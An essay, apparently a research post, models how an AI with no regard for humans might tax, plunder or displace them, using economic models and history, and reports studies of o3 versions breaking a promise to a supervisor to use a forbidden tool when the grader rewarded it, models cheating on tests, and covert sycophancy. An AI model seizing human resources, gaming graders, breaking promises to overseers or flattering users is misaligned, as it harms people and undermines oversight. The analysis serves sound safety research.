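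Some jobs might stay with humans for a long time. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends the model to physical tasks that are easy for people but require enormous computing power. Humans could keep these tasks indefinitely if computing power stopped growing, or if no amount of it were enough. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do. It found that people would remain cheaper at some of them for decades even if automation costs halved every year.

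These are good reasons to expect a newly powerful AI to want some human workers, but they are weaker for an AI with advanced nanotechnology. Human hands and brains are made of ordinary matter, so an AI that could place molecules precisely should be able to build something that did the same physical work. The computing needed might be large but would be finite.

In Restrepo's model, AIs eventually take over all the work that growth depends on, even if humans have a comparative advantage in some of it. The Freedonia example shows why. If Freedonia grew a thousandfold, it would want 30,000 hotdogs, but Sylvania could still supply only a few dozen. Freedonia would have to make nearly all its own hotdogs, so it wouldn't give more than 2.25 buns for one from Sylvania. In a competitive market the price would settle at that limit, and Freedonia would gain nothing from the trade. Even if it bargained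 as a single buyer, it could save at most 4 hours out of 26,000.

Restrepo thinks humans might keep work that growth doesn't depend on, such as hospitality, crafts and live performance. Their wages would still be lower than the cost of having computers do the same work. He estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that the economy's computing capacity could eventually reach 10⁵⁴. Even at the higher figure for the brain, 8 billion people would supply less than one part in 10²⁶ of that total. He concludes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but that in such a future we "would not be missed".

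### Competing for the same land and sunlight

A tiny share of a huge economy could still be enough to live on. Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AI, because they could always set up a zone without it and work as they did before. But he assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. He acknowledges that the argument fails if production also depends on other scarce resources, because people in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. Thompson and colleagues similarly argue that Restrepo's results hold only if AI can replace materials, space and energy as well as labour.

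The Econlib article treats limited land and electricity as good for workers, because scarcity keeps computing power expensive. But people need land and energy too. If an AI bids up the price of farmland to put solar panels on it, food becomes more expensive along with computing.

In Epoch AI's model, limited land can push wages down. Output depends on labour, capital and land, but growth can multiply only the labour and capital. Suppose a one percent increase in land alone would raise output by 0.1 percent. If AIs then multiply the workforce and its equipment a thousandfold, each worker's wage falls by half, unless better technology makes up for it. At a millionfold, it falls by three quarters. Technology might keep up for a long time, but Epoch AI argues that it must eventually run into physical limits. Wages could then fall to the cost of running an AI, which may be much less than the cost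 of feeding a person.

Trammell thinks this effect is weak at present. In his analysis, adding many robots reliably lowers wages only if robots are close to perfect substitutes for people and the economy has decreasing returns to scale, for instance because natural resources become crowded. Only a small share of output now pays for natural resources, so he thinks the crowding matters little as long as the economy isn't too different from today's. But an AI that wanted most of the Sun's light would create a very different economy.

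A rough calculation compares what a person and a machine could do with the same sunlight. If crops turn 1 percent of sunlight into food, feeding a body that runs on 100 watts takes 10,000 watts of sunlight. Solar panels with 20 percent efficiency would turn the same light into 2,000 watts of electricity. A machine as efficient as the human brain would need 20 watts, so the panels could run a hundred of them. If each machine could do the person's job, competition would hold the person's wage to the cost of 20 watts of electricity, about 1 percent of the price of their food.

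| Energy a machine needs to match one human brain | Machines that 2,000 watts could run |
|---|---|
| 700,000 watts (today's chips, higher estimate for the brain) | 0.003 |
| 7,000 watts (today's chips, lower estimate for the brain) | 0.3 |
| 2,000 watts | 1 |
| 20 watts (as efficient as the brain) | 100 |

Today's figures are based on a chip like Nvidia's H100, which performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 700 watts. For work that actually takes as much computing as a human brain does, people are still the more efficient use of sunlight. A machine becomes more efficient once it can do the same work on less than 2,000 watts. The brain runs on 20 watts, so that level is physically possible, and an AI with molecular manufacturing could probably get close to it or do better.

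The AI could feed people more efficiently by making food in factories, but even if it lost no energy doing so, each person would need as much power as five of these machines. People also sleep, spend years growing up, and need homes. The AI's wealth doesn't change this comparison, because a person's upkeep and the value of their work would both be smaller shares of a larger economy.

People who couldn't live on their wages might still live on rent. Restrepo points out that even if limited land and energy pushed wages down, total income from labour, land and other scarce resources would rise. He says that people "own these other factors just as we own labor". Someone with a small field could lease it to the AI for solar panels and buy food with the rent. But the AI would pay rent only if it had some reason not to take the field.

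## Would a patient ruler leave humans enough to keep producing?

An AI that could seize a farmer's field might still get more out of it by leaving him there and taking part of every harvest. The economist Henry Thompson builds a model on this idea in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). His AI gives no weight to human welfare and tries to make as many paperclips as possible, which requires zinc that humans own. Thompson starts with humans who can punish the AI, then removes their defences one by one, asking each time whether the AI would still have a reason to hold back.

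### Punishment and flight

The AI first either buys the zinc or steals it, and humans then decide whether to punish a theft, for example by fining the AI or limiting its electricity. The AI gains most from a theft that goes unpunished, less from buying, and least from a theft that humans punish. Humans will punish a theft only if they lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it. Suppose they would lose 50 by tolerating it. If they would lose 20 by punishing it, they will do so, and the AI will foresee this and buy the zinc. If they would lose 80 by punishing it, they will tolerate the theft, and the AI will steal. Thompson adds that people might sensibly tolerate some thefts, as societies already tolerate some crime.

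Thompson then supposes that no government can punish the AI, but that equally strong AIs rule the neighbouring areas. He takes the logic from the economist Charles Tiebout, who argued in 1956 that people choose between local governments by moving. If one AI took everything, people would permanently move some of their production to a neighbour that took less. An AI that cared enough about its later income would therefore take only part of what people made. Thompson calls this a "market for theft".

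The threat to leave works only if the AI wants people to stay. If it wanted their land for solar panels, their leaving would help it. The neighbouring AIs would also need a reason to let people in, and an AI that could mine zinc more cheaply with its own machines would have no use for the refugees' mining skills.

### One ruler and no way out

In the next version, humans have nowhere else to go, because there is only one AI or the AIs have agreed not to compete. Thompson assumes that this AI can control any other AIs it delegates work to, which the economist Joshua Gans had doubted. Humans have no choices left to make, so how they are treated depends on what the AI would gain by restraint.

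Thompson's answer comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in 1993 that a bandit strong enough to rule a territory permanently can collect more by taxing it than by raiding it now and then. Such a ruler has what Olson called an encompassing interest, meaning that he takes a large enough share of what his subjects produce to lose heavily when they produce less. He therefore leaves them enough to give them a reason to keep working.

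Suppose the AI can get *S* in the first year by taking everything, or *T* every year by taxing. If it takes everything, people have less reason to work and perhaps fewer tools, so it gets only *s* in each later year. With a discount factor of *d*, taxing forever is worth *T* + *dT* + *d*²*T* + …, or *T*/(1 − *d*), and taking everything is worth *S* + *ds*/(1 − *d*). Taxing is therefore at least as good when *T* is at least (1 − *d*)*S* + *ds*, or equivalently when *d* is at least (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*).

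Suppose the AI could either seize 100 units from people at once and collect only 10 a year afterward, or tax them 30 a year from the start. It would choose to tax if its discount factor were at least 70/90, or about 0.78. With a factor of 0.9, taxing is worth 300 in total and plunder 190, while with a factor of 0.5, taxing is worth 60 and plunder 110.

An agent with a discount factor of 0.78 is quite impatient, since it would want almost 29 percent interest a year to lend money. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be far more patient than that, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. However, the risk of losing power would give it less reason to save anything for later. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a constant yearly chance of being overthrown, it would still tax rather than plunder as long as that chance was below about 18 percent.

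Thompson thinks such an AI might even limit its own power, because people who trusted it to keep to a fixed tax rate might produce so much more that it ended up with more zinc. He also warns against designing AIs to care only about the near future, which some researchers have suggested as a way to stop them from seeking power. In his model, such AIs would be the most likely to plunder. He notes that the same reasoning applies to an AI that enslaved people and wanted to keep them productive.

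### When machines can use the same land

Thompson's ruler gets little after plundering because only ruined people are left on the land. A self-sufficient AI could put machines there instead. If they yielded 60 a year, the AI would prefer taxing only if its discount factor were at least 70/40, or 1.75. A discount factor can't be greater than 1, so the AI would take the land however patient it was.

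| Yearly yield after plunder | Discount factor needed for taxing to pay |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.88 |
| 30 | 1 |
| 60 | 1.75 (impossible) |

The tax in this example is 30 a year. If the yield after plunder is also 30, only a perfectly patient AI could do as well by taxing. If the yield is higher, patience makes things worse for humans, just as it made conquering Sylvania more attractive to Freedonia. With a discount factor of 0.9, taxing is still worth 300, but taking the land is now worth 640. With a factor of 0.99, taxing is worth 3,000 and taking the land is worth 6,040.

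By assuming that *T* is greater than *s*, the model therefore assumes that humans are worth keeping. Thompson defends this in a footnote by appealing to comparative advantage: an AI might leave zinc to humans and save its own processors for designing nanomachines. That gives the tax some value, but an AI with molecular manufacturing could probably get far more from machines running on the same sunlight.

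The AI would have to build the machines first, which might delay humans' loss of their land. With a discount factor of 0.9, taking the land would still be better for the AI unless the machines cost more than 340, or over eleven years' tax. With a factor of 0.99, the threshold rises to 3,040, or about a century's tax. An AI with only a few machines might put them on the best land and go on taxing people everywhere else. But it could spend the tax on more machines, and machines that can copy themselves would soon be cheap.

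Thompson concludes that humans face the worst outcome only if they can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. But if machines would yield more than taxing humans, a self-sufficient AI that nobody could punish or escape would take everything even if it were perfectly patient.

### Payment in advance

In Thompson's last version, the AI has only one chance to deal with humans, so it has no future taxes to protect. He bases it on Leeson's *Trading with Bandits* (2007), a study of how villagers in Africa traded with armed caravans that could easily have robbed them. Humans decide how much zinc to produce before the AI acts. If they produce a lot, the AI steals it. If they produce only enough for themselves, there is little to steal, but the AI can pay them now for zinc they will make later.

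Let *E* be what trading with humans is worth to the AI, and *I* what it would gain by ignoring them and doing something else. Because the zinc comes later, the AI values the trade now at only *dE*, where *d* is its discount factor. It will pay in advance if *dE* is at least *I*, so *d* must be at least *I*/*E*. If trading is worth 40 and ignoring humans is worth 30, the AI needs a discount factor of at least 0.75. But if it could use the same effort to make 50 worth of zinc itself, it would need a factor of at least 1.25, which is again impossible.

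Even then, the outcome in Thompson's model looks mild, because the AI ignores the humans, who go on making just enough zinc for themselves. He assumes that the AI gains less from robbing such poor people than from ignoring them, because theft takes energy and attention it could use better elsewhere. That is plausible if the AI could take only a little stored zinc, but much less so if it wants the mine. Even if people refused to dig up zinc, they couldn't stop the AI from digging it up itself.

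Thompson says that humans are worse off here than under a ruler who taxes them. Yet in his model, the payoff to humans is highest when the AI does pay in advance, because he assumes that humans receive the market price. A single AI wouldn't have to offer that much. Leeson points out that a caravan with no competitors could have paid villagers barely more than they would have had without any trade.

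### How villagers traded with armed caravans

Leeson's villagers lived inland from the coast of Angola in the second half of the nineteenth century and collected ivory, beeswax and wild rubber. Caravans, most often of about 70 or 80 people, came to get these goods for export. The caravans controlled the supply of guns, most villages had no defences, and caravans that robbed a village could escape to the coast. Leeson uses the reports of about 20 European travellers to work out why caravans often traded instead.

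According to these reports, villagers kept little in stock and asked for payment in advance. They took cloth, alcohol and tobacco, much of which they soon used up, so the traders couldn't take it back. Then they spent months or years gathering what they owed. A trader who had already paid had a reason to keep his debtors alive and to stop other caravans from robbing them. If the villagers didn't deliver, he could take whatever they had. One trader seized ten men and ten goats from a chief who couldn't pay. By the end of the century, legal exports from the remote interior through Angola were worth close to $4 million a year.

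Payment in advance gave much less protection to villages whose wealth was in slaves and livestock, because a caravan could take these immediately. Such villages also demanded tribute from traders before dealing with them. Suppose trading was worth 40 to a caravan and plunder 30. With a discount factor of 0.9, the caravan would value later delivery at 36, so it would pay up to 6 in tribute to trade rather than plunder. An impatient caravan would rob the village. Leeson thinks tribute from patient traders helped to make up for losses to robbery.

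As further support, he notes that credit appears rarely in accounts from the first half of the century, when slaves mattered more to the trade, and often in later ones. This is suggestive, but most of his sources describe the later period, so earlier credit may have gone unrecorded. He also has no count of how many caravans traded and how many robbed. His evidence shows that the weak could sometimes trade with people strong enough to rob them, but not how often they were robbed instead.

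The traders needed villagers to find the elephants and collect the rubber, and they weren't trying to replace the villages with something more productive. An AI that wanted land would be more like a caravan looking for slaves or livestock, because what it wanted would already be there when it arrived.

### When the strong wanted the land

Settlers in the United States got land from Native Americans both by treaty and by war. *Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994) uses an economic model to explain when the two sides would negotiate and when they would fight. Fighting destroys lives and property on both sides, so both can gain from agreeing on a price, unless the losses from fighting are small enough or negotiating is difficult enough.

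*Trade or raid* (Candela and Geloso, 2020) expresses the condition as a formula in which each side's surplus from trade is what fighting would cost it, minus what it would gain by fighting, minus what trading would cost it. If a war would cost settlers 50 and win them 30, while negotiating would cost them 5, they would be 15 better off negotiating. If taxpayers elsewhere covered 40 of the war's cost, leaving the settlers to pay 10, the settlers would be 25 better off fighting.

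Anderson and McChesney compared this reasoning with the historical record of treaties and battles. According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War the number of battles rose sharply while treaties stopped. Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West* adds that Congress voted in 1871 to stop ratifying treaties with Native peoples, and that Native Americans had received a total of about $800 million for their land by the twentieth century.

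Anderson and McChesney think the rise of a permanent federal army did much to cause this change. Settlers had once had to fight for themselves or rely on local militias. Now they could leave the fighting to soldiers whom others paid for, and officers could win promotion through war. The historian Robert Wooster gives the army's strength as just over 7,000 in 1834 and about 28,000 in 1874. But other things changed too. The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* explains that eastern tribes were mostly farmers whose neighbours recognised their rights to particular land. The Plains peoples followed the bison, so it was harder to settle who could sell which land. Counts of treaties and battles can't show how much of the change was due to the army.

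A treaty also doesn't show that the weaker side got good terms. Suppose a people's land is worth 100 to them, and they would lose 10 by fighting a war, whether they won or lost. If they had an even chance of keeping the land, they would refuse any offer below 40. If they had only a one in ten chance, fighting would leave them no better off than giving the land away. The more likely the stronger side is to win, the less it needs to offer.

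In *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020) argue that settlers also used violence to lower the price of land before they made an offer. In their model, settlers decide how much violence to use, the Indigenous people decide how strongly to resist, and then the settlers offer to buy. If the people refuse, war follows. Violence here includes threats, and settlement that drives away game and spreads disease. They find that violence lets settlers pay less, and that outside supporters who make resistance easier reduce the violence and raise the price. In *The elasticity of force*, Wood (1992) tested a similar idea on actual treaties and concluded that the US government used its military strength to pay less for land. Commonplace's *Indian Treaties Redux* reports the historian Colin Calloway's view that treaties did more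 than war to deprive Native peoples of their land.

Even when the US government agreed in writing to a price for land, it did not always pay. The Independent Institute describes how the Santee Sioux of Minnesota sold 24 million acres to the government in 1851 for $1,410,000, about 6 cents an acre, but the government failed to pay what it owed. After a crop failure in 1862, the Sioux tried to take the land back and lost a war that lasted a month.

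Candela and Geloso offer a more hopeful case. The Acadians, French settlers around the Bay of Fundy in present-day eastern Canada, lived peacefully beside the Mi'kmaq for more than a century. By 1755 there were about 16,000 Acadians and no more than 2,500 Mi'kmaq, so the settlers had a reasonable chance of winning a war. But they had no state to fight it for them, and both peoples made decisions in assemblies that required near-unanimous agreement, so a few people who wanted war couldn't easily impose its burdens on everyone else. The two peoples also traded furs, but Candela and Geloso doubt this was enough to keep the peace, because there were wars in regions with a fur trade more than twenty times as large.

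The Acadians and the Mi'kmaq also wanted different land, which may explain their peace as much as their institutions do. Acadians built dykes and farmed drained marshes, and left the wooded uplands to the Mi'kmaq for hunting. The arrangement ended when British settlers wanted the farms and pressed for the Acadians' removal. In 1755 the British army and navy began deporting the Acadians, and at least 7,000 had to leave.

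A self-sufficient AI would have to fight wars with its own resources, as the Acadians would have, so it couldn't ignore what a war would use up. But it might need only a tiny share of those resources to win, and it would have a use for the uplands as well as the marshes. The American record suggests that the strong will negotiate for land while fighting takes a lot of resources, and that negotiation helps the weak less as fighting takes fewer.

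### Could humans pay an AI to do less harm?

Thompson recognises that a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to rob humans of their zinc. It might still harm them by accident, for instance with heat or pollution from its factories. He suggests that humans could bribe it to do less harm, an idea he takes from the economist Ronald Coase. Suppose a factory earns 10 from a process whose smoke costs a nearby laundry 50. The laundry could pay the factory 20 to stop, and both would be better off. Thompson adds that the greater the harm, the harder people will try to find a way to pay.

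However much humans want to pay the AI to do less harm, they need to have something it wants. The laundry can pay in money because the factory's owner can spend it. An AI that makes everything it uses has nothing to buy from humans, so their money is worthless to it. Humans could offer work or goods instead, but these would have to be worth more to the AI than whatever it gave up by doing less harm.

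Giving up land peacefully, or promising not to resist, would save the AI only the cost of defeating them.

For humans to keep their daylight, the AI would have to forgo about 170,000 trillion watts of sunlight. Even if humans gave it all the power they now use in exchange, it would get back only about a ten-thousandth of that.

Humans would need to offer less in return for small favours. If the AI had two equally good sites for a factory, one in an empty desert and one upwind of a city, even a tiny benefit could persuade it to choose the desert. This might prevent much of the early harm, while the AI still had plenty of empty places to build. As it filled them, it would have to give up more each time it left people alone.

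Even an affordable bribe might not work. The AI could accept the payment and build upwind of the city anyway, unless people paid in instalments and could hold back the next one. Bribes could also make matters worse, because an AI that learned people would pay to avoid harm would have a reason to threaten harm it wouldn't otherwise have caused.

The AI would have reason to keep trading with humans year after year only if they offered something it wanted but could neither make nor take by force. Zinc and land would not meet this condition, because the AI could make its own zinc and take the land.

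## What might it want that only willing others can give?

Some goods consist in another person's free response, though most things people buy from one another do not. Bread is just as filling if a machine baked it or a thief stole it. But an AI that can make its own zinc still can't make a stranger's honest opinion, because an opinion the AI dictated wouldn't be the stranger's. Similarly, someone who wants a friend's forgiveness wants more than the words "I forgive you". She wants her friend to forgive her when he could have refused.

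Hume thought women had won a share of society's rights because men, who could have overpowered them, wanted their company and affection. A superintelligence might also want company, even if it could produce everything it used, though the pi calculator would not. If anyone's company would do, it could still be indifferent to humans. If it wanted human company in particular, it would care about what people thought and felt as an end in itself, so it would no longer be fully indifferent.

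Whether such a want would protect humans depends on four things: whether force destroys what the AI wants, whether the AI could build a better partner, whether a counterfeit would satisfy the AI, and whether the partner must be human. Force here includes both threatening people and rewriting their brains.

| What the AI wants | Does force destroy it? | Could it build a better partner? | Would a counterfeit do? | Must the partner be human? |
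|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Yes | Yes, if the partner is free to refuse | No | No, but the AI must respect its judgement |
| Affection | Threats do, but rewriting a brain may not | Probably | Only if seeming loved is enough | Only if it is attached to particular people |
| Approval | Yes, if it wants an honest verdict | Probably | Yes, if it wants only the signal | Only if it wants its makers' approval |
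| Status | It destroys admiration but not rank | Yes | Only if the look of admiration is enough | No |
| Play | Not necessarily | Yes | Only if the look of a contest is enough | No |
| Conversation | Partly | Yes | Only if scripted replies are enough | No |
| Criticism | Yes, if critics can hide what they think | Mostly | No | No, but it must think differently |
| Surprise | It can distort what the AI learns | Yes, except for facts about humans | No | Only for facts about humans |

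### Recognition

In *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807), the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel argues that a being is self-conscious only because another self-conscious being acknowledges it. To recognise someone in this sense is to treat them as a free person with a standing of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, in Hegel's story, someone who attacks another person's property wants the owner's acknowledgement more than the property, and risks her life to show that it matters more to her than staying alive. But the fight can't produce mutual recognition, because it ends with one side dead or enslaved.

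The philosopher Alexandre Kojève emphasized the winner's disappointment. *Introduction To the Reading of Alexandre Kojève* quotes his conclusion that "the Master never attains his end". The master risked his life for recognition but got it only from a slave, whom he uses as a thing. In a seminar talk, Boucher (1998) explains that, on Kojève's reading, the master has pleasure but lacks recognition by an equal. Recognition succeeds only if each side gives up its hold on the other and, as Hegel puts it, "lets the other again go free".

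An AI that wanted recognition from humans would therefore have a reason not to kill or enslave them. But part of the master's trouble is that he looks down on the slave, and a superintelligence might look down on free humans too. A chess grandmaster gets little satisfaction from a beginner's praise, even when it is freely given. The AI might care much more about recognition from another AI.

It is also unclear whether every self-conscious mind needs recognition. An AI could learn what it is by predicting its own behaviour and checking the results, without caring whether anyone acknowledged it. So Hegel's argument gives an AI reason to be nice to humans only if it wants recognition, and intelligence alone may not produce that want.

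### Affection, approval and status

A frightened person can pretend to love an AI, but an AI with molecular machines might be able to change her brain so that she really loved it. That would satisfy an AI that wanted only sincere love, but not one that wanted people to come to love it for their own reasons.

Affection for particular people would protect them best, since nobody else can take their place. A father wouldn't exchange his daughter for a more affectionate child. But an AI that felt this way would care about those people for their own sake, so it wouldn't be indifferent. An AI that wanted affection but didn't care who gave it could design a more loving companion. Humans did something similar when they bred wolves into dogs, and they killed off the wolves across much of western Europe and the United States.

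The AI learns something from a judge's approval only if the judge might have disapproved. Suppose the AI writes a poem, and a free judge approves of 80 percent of good poems and 20 percent of bad ones. Her approval quadruples the odds that the poem is good. If the AI would kill her for disapproving, she will approve of good and bad poems alike, and her approval will leave the odds unchanged. The same is true of a judge that the AI built to admire everything it writes.

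A superintelligence might also be so persuasive that it could talk almost anyone into approving. It would then learn as little from their approval as if it had threatened them, unless it limited its influence over them. Limiting its influence would be easier with judges who were harder to sway than humans, which is another reason humans may be poor partners for it.

People value status partly because it brings help and deference. A self-sufficient AI wouldn't need the help, so it would seek status only if it valued status for its own sake. If it wanted to be stronger than everyone else, it wouldn't need anyone's consent. Admiration would have to come from others who could withhold it, but the AI might prefer admirers who understood its achievements better than humans could.

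### Play and conversation

Competition doesn't always need willing opponents. Many Roman gladiators were slaves, and they fought hard because their lives depended on it. An AI that enjoyed contests could force people to compete, but it would probably find them too easy to beat. The best chess programs are roughly 800 points stronger than the best humans on the Elo rating scale. With that gap, the weaker player can expect to win about 1 percent of the points available in their games.

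Omohundro's chess robot, whose only goal is to win games against good players, would do better to build its own opponents. In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber recalls an IBM network that learned backgammon in the 1990s by playing against itself. A superintelligence could make opponents as strong as it liked and leave them free to win, since games they were secretly told to lose would only look like contests.

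Conversation depends more on willingness, because a frightened person will say what she thinks the AI wants to hear. The AI could still force her to answer factual questions, or read the answers from her brain. If it wanted company, it could build a partner that matched its speed and knowledge. It would have a special use for human partners only if it wanted to hear from people who had lived human lives.

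### Criticism and surprise

An AI whose only goal is to calculate pi has no use for friendship or admiration, but it might have a use for good criticism. Waser claims that varied minds solve problems better. If so, even this AI has some reason to keep independent critics. The reason is stronger the more humans would notice that critics the AI designed itself would miss.

Suppose there is a one in a million chance that the AI's plans contain a flaw that would lose it half of everything, and that its own critics would find the flaw nine times out of ten. If humans would find one in every thousand flaws that those critics missed, their expected value to the AI would be 5 × 10⁻¹¹ of everything. That is about three times what the AI would lose by delaying its expansion for a month, but about a quarter of what it would lose by delaying a year. If humans would find only one in ten thousand, their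 expected value would be less than the loss from a month's delay.

Humans would also have their own interests, and might give bad advice in the hope of regaining control. The AI could protect itself by checking each criticism, since confirming a mistake is often easier than finding it. But it could get this help from a few hundred advisers, and it wouldn't have to leave them free if it could read their opinions from their brains.

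A curious AI might want humans around because they surprised it. If the AI asks a yes-or-no question and thinks the chance of a yes is *p*, it can expect to learn −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits from the answer. That is 1 bit when *p* is 0.5, about 0.47 when *p* is 0.9, and about 0.08 when *p* is 0.99. The better the AI understood people, the less it would learn from each answer.

Unpredictability isn't enough to make something interesting, either. A coin toss gives a full bit of information every time, but the AI would learn nothing useful by watching more tosses. It would want to watch humans only while watching them improved its understanding of something.

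Schmidhuber, who works on artificial curiosity, told The Hindu that AIs will be "super interested in us" as long as they don't understand life and civilisation. He expects them to be much more interested in other AIs in the long run. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he compared this to the way people lose interest in things they understand.

He still expects humans to be safe, because AIs will leave for space, where there is a billion times more sunlight. But he also says AIs will expand to wherever there are resources, and he doesn't explain why that would exclude Earth. While AIs were still curious about people, they would have some reason not to use force, since captives might show them only how people behave in captivity. But they could avoid that problem by watching people in secret.

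### Could the AI make better company?

Soares thinks a sufficiently capable AI would stop trading with humans once it could rearrange their atoms into "an even better trading partner". In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he adds that it might instead build a drone it wouldn't have to pay. He says humans would be safe if the AI enjoyed having them around more than any puppets it could make out of them. He finds it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but says it might then build an improved copy of them, which he doesn't count as sparing humans.

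The best reply to the objection that an AI could build its own companions is that a companion made to order can't give it independent recognition or surprise. If the AI decides what its companion will think of it, the companion's praise only repeats the AI's own opinion. So although a drone that works for free is better than a human miner, a friend who has no choice may be worse than a human friend.

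But an AI could make a mind without deciding what that mind would think, just as parents have children without being sure of their approval. It could start a thousand minds from random settings, let them grow up without interference, and ask what they thought of it. If it then deleted the 900 that disliked it, the praise of the other 100 would mean very little. To get an honest verdict, it would have to keep its critics too, or decide which minds to keep before hearing their opinions. It would face the same problem with humans if it spared only those who praised it.

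So humans' independence protects them less than it first seems to, because the AI could make minds that were just as independent, thought faster and needed less energy. If it feared rivals, it could make independent minds no stronger than humans.

A superintelligence couldn't replace people whose history mattered to it. A new mind can't be one of the engineers who built the AI, just as an actor can't become someone's real father. If the AI wanted its makers' forgiveness or approval, only they could give it, and the AI would have to leave them free to refuse. But this desire might protect only a few thousand people.

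### Where such wants might come from

Language models learn from text written by people who wanted friends, praise and someone to talk to. The models might absorb these wants, as Heylighen thinks, or only learn to describe them.

Developers also train models with rewards that depend on approval from people or automated graders. A model trained this way might come to want people's real approval, or only a high score. It might also want neither, and seek approval because it expects its developers to change it if they are displeased. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns against assuming that a model shaped by reward must care about reward itself, since closely related motivations are about as plausible.

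An AI that trained alongside other agents might come to want allies or rivals. But those agents would probably be other AIs, so it might never want human company. Developers could also reward an AI for learning new things, and it might then value knowledge for its own sake. Even without that reward, it might be curious because knowledge helped it reach its other goals.

If an AI wanted real friendship as a final goal, it would have an instrumental reason to leave its friends free, and that reason could remain after it no longer needed human workers. It would probably keep wanting friendship, because agents tend to protect their final goals, as Bostrom argues. But if the AI sought approval only because people controlled its power supply, it would stop seeking approval once they lost that control. For the pi calculator, criticism and discovery could only be means to calculating more digits.

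### What current models seem to want

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested whether models care more about pleasing their users or the grader, the automated process that scores their answers. They gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded one style of computer code and users preferred another, and trained the other copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. If both copies tended to write in the style they believed the grader rewarded, they were siding with the grader over users.

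The researchers applied this test to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run that developed its abilities without safety training. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports results on 14 coding tests. On average, the later versions sided with the grader more than the earliest did. The models' preferences between users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law changed comparatively little.

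In another experiment, a model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. Some copies believed the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. Others believed the reverse. The table shows how often each version broke its promise, with about 300 attempts per figure.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
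|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version mostly followed the grader's apparent preferences, whether or not OpenAI's leaders shared them. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests for reward. On one coding style, the cheating version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

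These results suggest that reward can teach a model to pursue a score at the expense of what people want from it. They don't show whether the model values the score for its own sake or as a means to something else, because Højmark and colleagues' measure counts both. The results also come mainly from coding tasks, and none of the o3 versions was the one OpenAI released. The tests also didn't let a model choose between earning approval and forging it.

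A self-sufficient AI with either motive would have little reason to keep humans. If it wanted the score itself, it could take over the grader and give itself any score. If it had sought high scores only to stop people from changing it, it could ignore people once they could no longer change it. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests that developers could encourage safe behaviour by giving AIs what they want, and considers reward-seeking the most notable want that might take few resources to satisfy. But if humans can satisfy it with few resources, an AI that controls its own computers probably can too.

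*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) studied a wider range of wants. Twenty models from ten companies chose between pairs of tasks and started work on the ones they chose, so they weren't merely stating a preference. The models strongly avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome to the person asking. On average, such a question scored 310 Elo points lower than an otherwise similar one, so a model would pick it over the other about one time in seven.

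Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because the models avoid displeasing people without openly flattering them. It could reflect a desire for approval or a habit left over from training. Either way, an AI that answers only when it expects to please people won't learn what they honestly think of it.

The models also preferred questions from people who sounded distressed, which might suggest an interest in helping, but they liked "leisure" questions best. To write these, the researchers let models write whatever they wanted, then worked out what questions would lead to similar answers. Another model labelled 336 of 400 freely written essays "contemplative", and common subjects included memory, attention and silence. Given tools and free time, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

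These are solitary activities, but the tools didn't give the models anyone to talk to, so the experiment can't show whether they would have chosen company. More capable models had more consistent preferences. They were less likely to prefer one question to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. A superintelligence might therefore have definite wants, but this result doesn't show whether they would involve other people.

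Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared models' stated preferences with how they moved around a virtual environment and which conversation topics they chose. The two generally agreed, though more closely in some models than in others, and changes to the set-up altered the responses. Even if a preference is stable, offering to satisfy it may not motivate a model. Wang and colleagues report that Zhou and Ackerman tried in 2026 to get models to work harder by offering them things they preferred, and found no reliable effect.

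A more direct test would let a model choose between a real person's verdict, which might be harsh, and praise that it knew to be fake. If it kept choosing the real verdict even when nobody could reward or punish it, that would be some evidence that it wanted something fake praise couldn't provide.

### Humans as a source of information

An AI with no interest in company might still want to know about humans. We would be its only example of a species that evolved and built a technological civilisation. It could study us to learn how evolution shapes minds, how societies develop, and where its own goals came from. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* objected that Soares's argument leaves out this scientific value.

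Records would supply much of this information, and the archive of brains that *Not more paperclips* describes would supply more. DNA can hold around 200 million gigabytes per gram, so if each brain scan took up a million gigabytes, scans of all 8 billion people would fit in about 40 tonnes of DNA. That is about a ten-millionth of the weight of everyone's bodies.

The case for keeping living people is stronger if the AI doesn't yet know what it will want to find out. An AI that spares humans can still kill them later, but it may be unable to bring them back once they are dead. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open option value. The AI might also discover that it had misunderstood its own goals and wanted human company.

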